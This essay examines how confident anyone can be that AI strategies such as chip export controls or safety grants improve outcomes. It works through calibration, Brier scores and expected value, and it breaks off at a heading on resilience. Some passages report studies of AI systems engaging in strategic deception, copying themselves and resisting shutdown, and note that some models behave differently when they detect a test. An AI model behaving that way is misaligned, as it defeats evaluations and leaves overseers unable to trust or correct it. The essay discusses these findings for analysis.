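# How confident can we be that a strategy for advanced AI will improve outcomes?

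## What a judgement about AI strategy claims, and what calibration means

A strategy for advanced AI is a course of action meant to change how people develop, govern or use the most capable AI systems. For example, a foundation might fund a safety laboratory, or a government might require companies to test models before release or limit who can buy the specialised chips that large models run on. Writers on the subject also call these actions interventions. People who agree that advanced AI matters a great deal still disagree about which interventions improve the future, which make it worse, and how much confidence is justified.

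"Advanced" has no settled threshold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence by ability, as AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence as AI that would be far more capable still. Open Philanthropy's late 2020 essay *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* defines transformative AI by its effects, as software that changes the course of the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By that definition, even a few narrow systems could qualify if they automated parts of nuclear command and so caused a large war.

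### One question, two answers

Would stricter controls on chip exports make the arrival of advanced AI safer? The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 members of both parties in Congress wanted tighter restrictions. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained three measures. The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act would require allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

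Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is among those who favour going further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls the Match and Overwatch bills a good first step. He wants democracies to hold the lead in AI because he expects it to become the main source of military and economic power. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a newsletter essay that answers a post by Zilan Qian, gives a reason closer to safety. It argues that the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects) grows as powerful AI spreads to more hands, and that export controls slow the spread.

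alesziegler, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, fears the same catastrophe but draws the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence may be close, alesziegler argues, the world needs an international pause, and chip controls make one harder to get because they antagonise Chinese leaders. If the controls work, they also lengthen the American lead, so the United States would have more to give up in any deal between equals.

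### What a "yes" asserts

Answering yes means judging that the world with the stricter controls would be better than the world without them, which is called the counterfactual. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% with the controls and 22% without them should answer yes, even though both figures are high. Someone who puts it at 2% with the controls and 1% without may be optimistic about AI but should still answer no.

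People easily lose sight of the comparison because they see only one of the two worlds. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Sebastian Mallaby says he backed the chip export controls in 2022 but began to doubt them in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek produced an impressive model despite them. Chris McGuire, who worked on the policy in the Biden White House, replies that Chinese companies themselves complain of a shortage of computing power, and that without the controls China would have built some of the largest AI data centres in the world. Both accept the same facts about DeepSeek, but Mallaby compares them with what he had hoped the policy would do, while McGuire compares them with what he thinks would have happened without it. McGuire makes the right kind of comparison, though nobody can check his judgement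 about what would have happened.

The counterfactual also needs a date and a baseline. McGuire recounts that the Trump administration blocked one Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025, reversed itself in July, and in December agreed to sell China the more powerful H200. The alternative to stricter controls is therefore whatever this shifting policy would otherwise have become, not an absence of controls. When Amodei credits past controls with much of the American lead, he is comparing some controls with none, so his claim is only indirectly relevant to the bills now before Congress.

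Open Philanthropy's essay uses the term "intermediate goals" for concrete aims, such as stricter controls on China's access to chips, that people pursue because they expect them to lead to better final outcomes. The final outcome is how things turn out for everyone once advanced AI has arrived. Chip controls are expected to improve it through several steps. They reduce China's supply of chips, which lengthens the American lead, and American developers use part of that lead for safety work, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues examine the later steps in a version that Leopold Aschenbrenner, an advocate of racing ahead, put forward in 2024. They object that it assumes the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and that China would not go to war to prevent an American superintelligence. Either assumption could turn out to be false even if the United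 States kept its lead.

### Three separate doubts

One doubt is whether the action will achieve its immediate aim. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the controls are difficult to enforce and chip smuggling is reportedly widespread. McGuire conceded a larger gap to Mallaby, which was that no rule then stopped a Chinese company from training its models on American cloud services. The White House has added provisions to the Overwatch bill that cover Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres. McGuire also argued that the controls have more effect over time, since each new generation of models needs more chips.

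Another doubt is whether a strategy's success would help or harm, which the literature calls sign uncertainty. Qian raises this doubt about export controls, arguing against treating them as a safety measure because they sour relations with the Chinese researchers and officials whose cooperation on safety the West wants. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* grants some of this, but answers that the institutions working on engagement are mostly not the ones working on controls, and that Chinese companies have their own reasons to take precautions.

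The size of the effect also matters. Mallaby thinks a lead of three to six months in the underlying models may matter less than how fast a country adopts AI in its economy and armed forces. McGuire agrees that the speed of adoption matters, but thinks no advantage in adoption could make up for being 18 to 24 months behind in the models. They are discussing national advantage, but the same question arises for safety, where a few extra months might allow a lot of testing or almost none.

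These doubts are distinct, but evidence on one can be mistaken for evidence on another. Reports of smuggling suggest that the controls do less than intended, but not that they do harm. Better enforcement would resolve only the doubt about whether the controls succeed, and if alesziegler is right about the direction of the effect, it would make matters worse.

People can also agree about where the technology is going and still disagree about whether tighter controls would help. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) ties the whole case for tight controls to the prospect of superintelligence, and supports looser ones on the ground that AI progress had levelled off. That premise did not last. By June, Amodei could point to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities threatened banks and critical infrastructure. But rejecting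 the premise does not establish that controls should be tight. The former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman, whose argument Brookings describes, would tighten controls if superintelligence is within reach, while Alesziegler would loosen them in that case because superintelligence is within reach. A shared fear of racing does not settle the question either, since Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that his worry about a race and his support for controls "aren't really opposed".

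### Credence, expected value and what counts as better

A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability. Someone with a credence of 60% that stricter controls would help thinks they are somewhat more likely than not to help. The standard way to choose between options using credences is to compare their expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

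Open Philanthropy gives an example of two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. The second has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, but a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, half that of the first.

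McGuire's account of the White House in 2022 has the same structure. Some of his colleagues were certain that more computing power would keep producing better AI, while he thought it a strong possibility. They did not need to agree, because they all expected the policy to be worthwhile "no matter what", with a large benefit if chips mattered a great deal and little downside if they did not. This reasoning is sound as long as the policy does no net harm in either case. Alesziegler expects controls to do serious damage if chips lead quickly to superintelligence, and agreeing on the probabilities would not resolve that dispute.

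The units in such a sum depend on a person's values. Suppose two people agree that a policy would cut the chance of existential catastrophe by one percentage point and delay AI's medical benefits by a year. Both count the delay as a loss of 15 units. One of them cares only about people now alive and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units, so for her the policy is worth 10 − 15 = −5. The other also counts all the generations who would never be born and sets the loss at 100,000, so for him the policy is worth 1,000 − 15 = 985. The weight a person gives to AI systems, if they turn out to have welfare of their own, could change the result just as much. Political values could too, since, as alesziegler notes, someone might prefer an American victory even if American AI were more dangerous. We therefore need to know what a person counts as better before asking how confident they are that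 a strategy is better.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and her other probabilities hold up equally well. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 70% cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated, whether or not the event happens.

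A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster says 30% every morning, which is the base rate, or overall frequency, of rain. Another looks at the clouds. She says 90% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them; she says 15% on the other 80, and it rains on 12. Both are perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are far more informative, because his don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

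The Brier score reflects both qualities. The score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not) and the forecast probability. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all her forecasts, and lower is better.

Over the 100 days, the man who repeats the base rate scores 0.21 and the woman who watches the clouds scores 0.12. A third forecaster reads the clouds exactly as she does, but says 99% when she says 90% and 1% when she says 15%. He scores about 0.137. His overconfidence makes his score worse than hers, but he still beats the man who repeats the base rate, even though that man is perfectly calibrated.

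The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because they get the best expected score by reporting the credence they actually hold. Someone whose credence is 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she reports it. If she says 90% to sound decisive, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

### Judgements that nobody can score

Calibration depends on feedback. A weather forecaster gets it every day, but someone who judges AI strategies may make only a few such judgements in a career. Suppose she assigns 80% probability to each of ten independent strategic claims and somehow learns which are true. If such claims are true only 60% of the time, she is overconfident, but there is still about a one in six chance that eight or more will be true and she will look well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated person would have about a one in eight chance of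 getting six or fewer right and looking overconfident. Ten cases are therefore too few to distinguish the two reliably. The claims would also probably differ in kind, and judging a research grant well is only weak evidence that the same person would judge a treaty well.

In practice, we probably wouldn't learn the truth about all ten. If Congress tightens the controls and advanced AI arrives without disaster, no one will see what would have happened if Congress had left them alone. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to check. Many of the outcomes are also decades away.

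The largest attempt to gather scorable forecasts in this area is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which in 2022 asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) about threats to humanity, including AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that only 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers, and that the next group comes due in 2030. The organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term views to trust. So far it has not, because the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero.

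For strategic judgements, then, "calibrated" has to mean something weaker than it does for rain forecasts. A calibrated person holds each belief with confidence proportional to the evidence for it, and checks that confidence where possible. Many parts of the chip question can be checked. People can put probabilities on whether Congress will pass the Match Act, whether sales of chipmaking equipment to China will then fall, how many months the best Chinese models will trail the best American ones a year later, and whether the two governments will hold talks on AI safety in the meantime. Each of these forecasts can be scored against what happens, and someone who turns out to be badly overconfident about them has reason to lower her confidence in the conclusion they support.

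There is no such test for the last link, from a longer lead to a safer arrival of advanced AI. The published case on each side consists of argument and analogy, mainly with nuclear weapons. That can justify leaning one way, but 95% confidence would require evidence about the link itself, and neither side of the chip debate has produced any.

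## Why "AI matters" does not show which action helps

Both sides of the chip debate believe that advanced AI will matter enormously, but this has not brought them closer to agreeing on what to do about chips. In a 2018 talk, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel explained why this belief settles so little. He was speaking at a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good. Many in that community were then thinking of moving into AI.

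### Importance and leverage

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) found three premises largely convincing: our effects on future generations matter most, technology will make their world very different from ours, and AI is likely to cause some of the largest changes. But he denied that working on AI must therefore be a very good way to influence the future.

Garfinkel's counterexample is an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well. Even if the man knew how much it would change the world, it is hard to name anything he could have done that would still affect us today and that he could have known would be good. Garfinkel thought the same of anyone present at the start of electricity, steel or the wheel. These people lacked leverage, the ability to change an outcome in a foreseeable direction. Importance may be necessary for leverage, but it isn't enough.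 On his account, leverage also requires something that could go one way or the other and will then stay that way for a long time.

The example shows that the inference fails, but not that AI is a case like 1780. People have sometimes been able to influence a dangerous technology. Open Philanthropy recounts how two American foundations paid for a study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar heard the findings in late 1991 and sponsored a programme that had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Unlike the Englishman, though, they had a definite problem to work on, because the warheads already existed and guarding or dismantling them would clearly help.

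### Three routes to a lasting effect

Garfinkel then considered a more specific possibility, that AI causes instability. States will compete for the military and economic benefits of AI, and shifts in power, new weapons or misjudgements could lead to a war between great powers. He found this plausible, but so under-researched that nobody could be confident AI would be destabilising. He added, admitting that it sounded callous, that a medium-sized war by historical standards might make little difference to the distant future. That reservation matters only to people who care mainly about the distant future, since preventing such a war is reason enough for anyone else to act.

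Another possibility is lock-in, where a decision about the design or governance of AI becomes permanent. The American constitution and the outcome of the Second World War have had effects of this kind, and the effects of the choices that shaped the major religions have lasted for thousands of years. Garfinkel thought that such cases were rare, and that cases where people could have predicted which choice would turn out well were even rarer. It is also hard to know what to make permanent when the conditions around it will change.

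The last route he considered was accidents. In 2018 the written case that an AI accident could end civilisation consisted mostly of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and some essays, and most of it predated the rise of deep learning. In the typical story, a single system became far more capable than all others, received a simple goal and caused disaster by pursuing it too literally. Garfinkel pointed out that developers normally shape a system's behaviour while its abilities grow, and that machines already learn things nobody can specify exactly, such as how to recognise a face. This part of the talk is now the most dated, because researchers have begun testing real models for deception and resistance to shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 such studies.

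Garfinkel also warned of what he called justification drift, in which a community stays equally interested in AI while its reasons for the interest keep changing. He said members should treat this as a sign that they may be reasoning towards a conclusion they already like. He thought the risk was real because AI is fun to talk about, few sceptical experts take the time to write detailed criticism, and nobody gets quick feedback on attempts to influence the distant future.

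New reasons can be better than old ones, but it matters whether confidence changed when the reasons did. Suppose someone was 90% sure that AI work was valuable because one system might suddenly leap ahead, then came to doubt this and began to cite great-power rivalry instead. If she is still 90% sure, she should be able to say either that she had already counted the rivalry or that it is about as strong a reason as the one she lost.

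Garfinkel still thought AI safety and governance were "head and shoulders above" most alternatives, because they had at least plausible routes to a long-term effect and he knew of no cause that offered high assurance of one. He also estimated that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on either with the very long term in mind. This comparison between fields gives a graduate a reason to consider a career in AI governance, but she needs other reasons to support one bill over another.

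### From "AI will be transformative" to "this action helps"

To get from the importance of AI to a particular action, someone has to establish five further things:

- AI creates a specific problem.
- People can change how that problem turns out by acting now.
- The proposed action would in fact change it.
- The side effects are smaller than the benefit.
- Others would not have done the same thing anyway.

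*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh for the forecasting group AI Futures, shows how to fill in the steps between "AI matters" and a particular action. Marsh wants the American government to keep a register of where advanced AI chips are and who owns them. The United States and China may one day want to limit the training of dangerous systems, and the register is meant to address the specific problem that each would suspect the other of hiding chips. Marsh argues that a register is feasible now because large data centres run hot and intelligence agencies can find them, but that each year of delay leaves more chips to trace. He thinks that measures that keep a deal possible have few bad side effects. On whether the government would create a register anyway, he believes that hardly anyone in it takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously.

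Each of these claims is open to dispute. *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) proposed a related idea, security features built into the chips themselves. The economist Tyler Cowen criticised it, saying it would drive a lot of activity underground. If a register had the same effect, it would produce the hidden computing power it was supposed to rule out.

The last step has become harder to establish since Garfinkel's talk, at least for donors. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a running list of who gives what, forecasts that Longview Philanthropy's spending on AI safety will rise from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation's from nothing to $250 million. A donor who funds a popular project may now only be replacing money that another donor would have given. More often, her grant makes some difference by starting the project a year earlier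 than it would have started without her.

Suppose each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So someone can find every step of an argument likely and still be right to think the conclusion is probably false.

### When multiplying misleads

The multiplication is only valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps held. People often estimate each step separately and then multiply as if the steps were independent. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the people behind a proposal understand the situation well, in which case each of its five steps has a 95% chance of holding, and a 25% chance that they have misread it, in which case each step has a 35% chance. Judged alone, each step has an 80% chance of holding, since 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.8. Multiplying 0.8 by itself for all five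 steps gives about 33%, but the chance that all five hold is about 58%, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

One step holding can also make another less likely to hold. If a problem is easy to change now, other people are more likely to change it, so the fifth step is less likely to hold when the second does.

A critic can make any proposal look unlikely to succeed by splitting its argument into more steps and still giving each step a probability of 80%. Ten such steps have a combined probability of only 11%. Splitting an argument into more steps does not make it weaker, so the probability of each step should rise as the steps get smaller.

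An action may also have several ways to succeed. A programme that trains people in AI policy could help if one trainee drafts a good law or another notices a danger while working at a company. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 55%. If both routes share the first step, that the problem exists, but are otherwise independent, the chance is 52%. But an action with more ways to help will often have more ways to do harm.

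Whether to act on a 33% chance of success depends on what happens in the other two-thirds of cases. The action only wastes money if the problem doesn't exist or someone else would have solved it, but it leaves the world worse off if its side effects outweigh its benefit. The same 33% can therefore be an excellent bet when failure would only waste money and a terrible one when failure would often do harm.

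### How a risk of harm changes the sum

A 2020 Open Philanthropy essay by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the funder's AI governance grants, illustrates this difference with two imaginary $1 million grants. Each has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, but the second also has a 20% chance of doing equal harm. That risk lowers the second grant's expected value from 40 units to 20 and raises the cost per unit from $25,000 to $50,000, even though the grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm.

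If the risky grant has a chance *q* of doing harm, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − *q* × 100, which is zero when *q* is 40%. In general, an action with a chance *p* of producing a benefit *B* and a chance *q* of doing a harm *H* has an expected value of *pB* − *qH*, and it breaks even when *q* = *pB*/*H*. If the harm would be twice as large as the benefit, the break-even chance falls to 20%, and Muehlhauser's risky grant would have an expected value of zero.

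| Chance of harm | Expected value if the harm is as large as the benefit | Expected value if the harm is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 10% | 30 | 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | −40 |

A funder with other uses for the money should turn down a grant well before its expected value falls to zero. If the next best grant would produce 30 units, the chance of an equally large harm has to stay below 10%. Muehlhauser reported that uncertainty about whether a goal would do good or harm often pushed it below the level at which his team would fund it.

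Suppose an action's possible benefit and harm are equally large, and let *s* be the credence that its effect, if it has one, will be good. The action's expected value is then *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1, times what it would be if any effect were certain to be good. Someone who is 90% sure of the direction should therefore count 80% of that value, falling to 50% for someone who is 75% sure and 20% for someone who is 60% sure.

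If AI matters a hundred times more than we thought, and the possible harm also comes about through AI, then the benefit and the harm both grow a hundredfold. The break-even chance stays the same, and an action that looked slightly harmful now looks very harmful. Higher stakes do justify accepting a lower chance of success when an action will either help or do nothing, since a 1% chance of gaining 10,000 units is worth 100. Muehlhauser's team practised what it called hits-based giving, in which a few large successes make up for many failures. He noted that this approach works much better when failed grants achieve nothing than when they backfire.

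In his real examples, it was hard to tell whether an action would help or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might improve politics by making everyone richer, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe. He found this uncertainty more often in governance than in technical research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

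### How little specialists agreed on

A year later, in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2021) said that after hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals with other veterans of the field, he had found "very little consensus" on which ones did more good than harm. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress lowers the risk of existential catastrophe, whether anyone could reliably align a broadly superhuman system, and how a catastrophe would most likely happen. He suspected that there was even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps only because the field had more veterans and so more opinions.

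Even when specialists disagree about which goals to pursue, some of them may be right and have good reasons. Muehlhauser said that his team did not need a consensus before spending heavily, but he believed that the lack of one in this case reflected real ignorance. He and several others had tried for years to work out which goals were worth pursuing and had made little progress. One reader, weeatquince, replied that hardly anyone had made a serious attempt. Weeatquince had seen almost no scenario exercises or systematic comparisons of options, and had heard from several research groups that nobody was doing such work. If so, the ignorance came partly from neglect, and more effort might have reduced it.

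In the meantime, Muehlhauser mostly advised people to prepare by building skills and credibility that would be useful in a later "crunch time", when governments and companies would make the most important decisions. He guessed that if this period came this century, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. It may therefore have begun already, which makes waiting for more clarity less attractive than it was in 2021.

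Open Philanthropy also commissioned a more systematic look at opinion. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) reports that the think tank Rethink Priorities invited 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about the field and received 107 responses in October and November 2022. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals. They also gave their overall plan for getting through the arrival of transformative AI, their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe and their expectations about timing. The public announcement contains none of the results, which Rethink Priorities keeps in a separate folder with a policy on how readers may share them. Even a strong majority among the 107 would only reflect opinion within one small community, and fewer than half of the people invited replied.

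By April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Muehlhauser was more willing to commit himself. He listed 12 American policies that he tentatively thought would reduce existential risk, including licences for developing the most capable models, independent safety testing and mandatory incident reports. He warned that any of them could do net harm even if his general picture was right. He also said that a year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research, but now weakly expected them to do harm because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind again. A judgement that one new consideration could reverse is a poor basis for a large irreversible commitment, though it may be good enough for a small grant.

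The doubts persisted among people who expected superintelligence soon. Marsh wrote in 2025 that opinions within AI Futures varied on export controls, and he reported "significant sign-uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about whether the effect is good or bad, about anything that strengthens the American position relative to China. If China is reluctant to make an agreement, a stronger America may persuade it to negotiate. If both countries already want one, a stronger America has less to fear from racing and may walk away. So Marsh could agree with export-control advocates about all the technical facts and still not know whether to support the controls, because that depends on what the two governments will want.

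### What the same funder supports now

In 2025, Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Emily Oehlsen revisited Muehlhauser's 2020 questions in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Since 2020, they write, AI has progressed rapidly, experts have come to agree more about the worst risks, experiments have produced the first evidence of AI systems misbehaving, and governments have grown more interested in AI as a source of power. But they still see "substantial uncertainty" about how different policies would affect the risks and benefits.

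Their money goes to three kinds of work. The first is finding ways to see what is happening, such as tests of what new models can do. The second is safeguards, including technical safety research and rules such as SB 53, a California law on safety practices at large developers. The third is training people and building institutions. They also fund people who disagree with each other. For example, they had funded the groups behind two papers with conflicting findings on whether language models help people make biological weapons.

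Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation has no "single theory of change for how to make AI go well". It funds a range of work that seems good in many possible futures. Its giving for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger said this was because more capable models had made useful safety experiments easier to run, so the field was now limited more by money and people than by promising ideas.

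According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field have kept growing, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. The largest grants it describes are $160 million for Resolution (a new organisation for alignment research), more than $70 million for Redwood Research (a technical laboratory), and $68 million for Epoch AI (which tracks progress in AI). Coefficient Giving says it is moving this fast because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and a wave of new donations may be coming.

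Those are reasons to act sooner and on a larger scale, but they don't show whether tighter regulation or faster development helps, the questions that troubled Muehlhauser in 2020. The funder seems to have dealt with these questions largely by making its biggest grants where there was least doubt about whether the effect would be good or bad. That is sensible, but it makes the roughly sixfold growth in its giving over two years only weak evidence that anyone has answered them. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, still invited strategic analysis alongside work on law and policy.

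### Is a credible risk enough?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks people can agree on a good deal before any of this is settled. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), he assumes that humanity will build superintelligence sooner or later, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of its arriving within five years. He argues that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it, and that even if progress is gradual, people might slowly lose control of their future. Because we should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment, he concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures.

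A reader called fergusq rejected both Chappell's probabilities and his conclusion. Fergusq argued that, even granting a 1% chance, AI risk is not neglected, because companies, universities and governments already spend heavily on it, and not tractable, because nobody can study a technology that does not exist. The growth in funding supports the point about neglect, though Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to carry them out. The point about tractability is weaker now that researchers can study deception and similar behaviour in working systems. Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment. His argument was never meant to show how to get from a real problem to an effective action.

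Some credible AI risks have stronger evidence behind them than others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the case for some other risks relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Expert opinion is more alarming than this evidence might suggest. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. However, the study's examples of catastrophe included a financial loss above $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction.

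Loss of control is the risk most central to Chappell's argument. To assess it, Uuk and colleagues looked at eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself to other computers. Three of the reviewers rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it, and produced a result that would hold in the real world. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Deception had the broadest support, with four of seven assessments weakly in favour, but many of the experiments had strongly prompted the models to behave as they did. The two studies of self-copying contradicted each other.

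The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and later ones are far more capable. The reviewers add that nobody could responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities, so the evidence may stay weak even if the danger is real. But they also favoured influential studies, which probably over-represent striking results. They recommend gathering better evidence, and advise regulators not to dismiss the risk or take resources away from risks backed by stronger evidence.

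Chappell's argument still holds, because it requires only a 1% chance of catastrophe, and weak evidence is compatible with that. It supports funding research, testing and preparation, which cost little compared with what is at stake. Measures that could do serious harm need a better estimate of the risk. Suppose a measure would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe but carries a 1% chance of causing a war that would be just as bad. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, the measure removes half a percentage point of risk and adds a whole one. If the chance is 20%, it removes ten points and adds one. The importance of AI does affect this choice, because the measure's benefit grows with the risk from AI while the risk of war stays the same.

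Even a good estimate of the risk would not show which measures count as precautions. Chappell acknowledges this in a footnote, leaving the form of the response to further discussion. Marsh worries that making data centres very secure to protect AI models from theft would also hide a developer's progress from everyone outside, and so make a secret leap to superintelligence more likely. Muehlhauser supported public funding for particular kinds of alignment research, but warned that if the government defined them too loosely, the money could advance AI's abilities more than the methods for keeping it safe.

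## Ways of stating how uncertain a strategic conclusion is

In 2022 Muehlhauser weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories, and a year later he weakly expected them to do harm. Readers cannot tell from "weakly" how far he had moved. His credence that the subsidies would help fell from 55% to 45% if the word meant 55% confidence each time, but from 70% to 30% if it meant 70%.

### Words, and the climate panel's two scales

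Words are quick, and they don't suggest more knowledge than the speaker has. But people differ widely in what they take "unlikely" or "almost certain" to mean, as Lewis (2023) notes in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has tried to fix the meanings. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave its authors two scales. The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities:

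| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These ranges are wide enough that two people could both call a strategy "likely" to help and still value it very differently. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, the strategy's expected value is 32% of the full benefit for someone who is 66% sure it will help, and all of it for someone who is certain. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore prefer a numerical range or a full distribution when there is enough information to give one. They also warn that readers may interpret the same word differently when the outcome is more serious, which is a particular problem when the possible outcomes include human extinction.

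The other scale, confidence, describes how well a finding is supported. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use judgement to combine the two into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. A level of confidence is not a probability, since we can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. For the same reason, under the guidance, authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

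The guidance also lets authors state a level of confidence when they know the direction of an effect but not its size. When the effect could go either way because the processes behind it are poorly understood, they should instead report the evidence and agreement, without a confidence level, and describe the conditions under which each direction would occur. An author who followed this advice on chip controls could state her confidence that the controls reduce China's supply of chips. She would have to explain what determines whether they make catastrophe less likely, such as whether the US and Chinese governments would otherwise make a deal.

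### How the International AI Safety Report does it

The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts helped to produce. Its summary says that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, but gives no odds. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, writes in the foreword that this edition draws on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts.

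The headline findings of the International AI Safety Report (2026) describe the state of the evidence on risks. For example, there are well-documented cases of fraud and other criminal uses of AI-generated content, but only limited systematic data on how common and how serious they are. For remedies, the report's press release describes performance instead, stating that many safeguards are improving but risk management techniques "remain fallible". "Fallible" could describe a safeguard that fails one time in ten or one time in ten thousand. Anyone choosing between strategies needs to know the failure rate and how good the evidence for it is.

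Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This makes a good test result weaker evidence both that a model is safe and that a safeguard works. Trusting such results too much could therefore lead us to underestimate the danger and overestimate the safeguard at the same time.

### One number, or a spread of outcomes

A single probability avoids the ambiguity of words such as "likely". Critics usually object that "12%" suggests expertise when it may be a guess. Lewis replies that rounding it to 10% loses information, and that the error grows when the figure is used in a longer calculation. In a five-step argument, rounding each step from 75% to 80% raises the chance that all five hold from about 24% to 33%.

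The measured effects of rounding single forecasts are smaller. Lewis cites research in which sorting forecasts into seven levels worsened everyone's Brier scores, but typical forecasters' scores by only about 1%. Rounding to the nearest 10% made a detectable difference only to superforecasters. Lewis suspects that other forecasters also lose accuracy, but too little for the studies to detect. That is plausible, but losses that small also suggest that rounding matters less than the other information a single number can leave out.

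The probability that a strategy does good doesn't show how large its effect would be. Muehlhauser's hypothetical risky grant has a 40% chance of doing good in both of two cases, but its expected value is 20 units if the possible harm equals the benefit and zero if the harm is twice as large. Only a distribution, which gives a probability for each size of effect, distinguishes the two cases.

Even a full probability distribution doesn't show where its figures came from. One based on made-up figures can look the same as one based on twenty years of records.

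### Resilience

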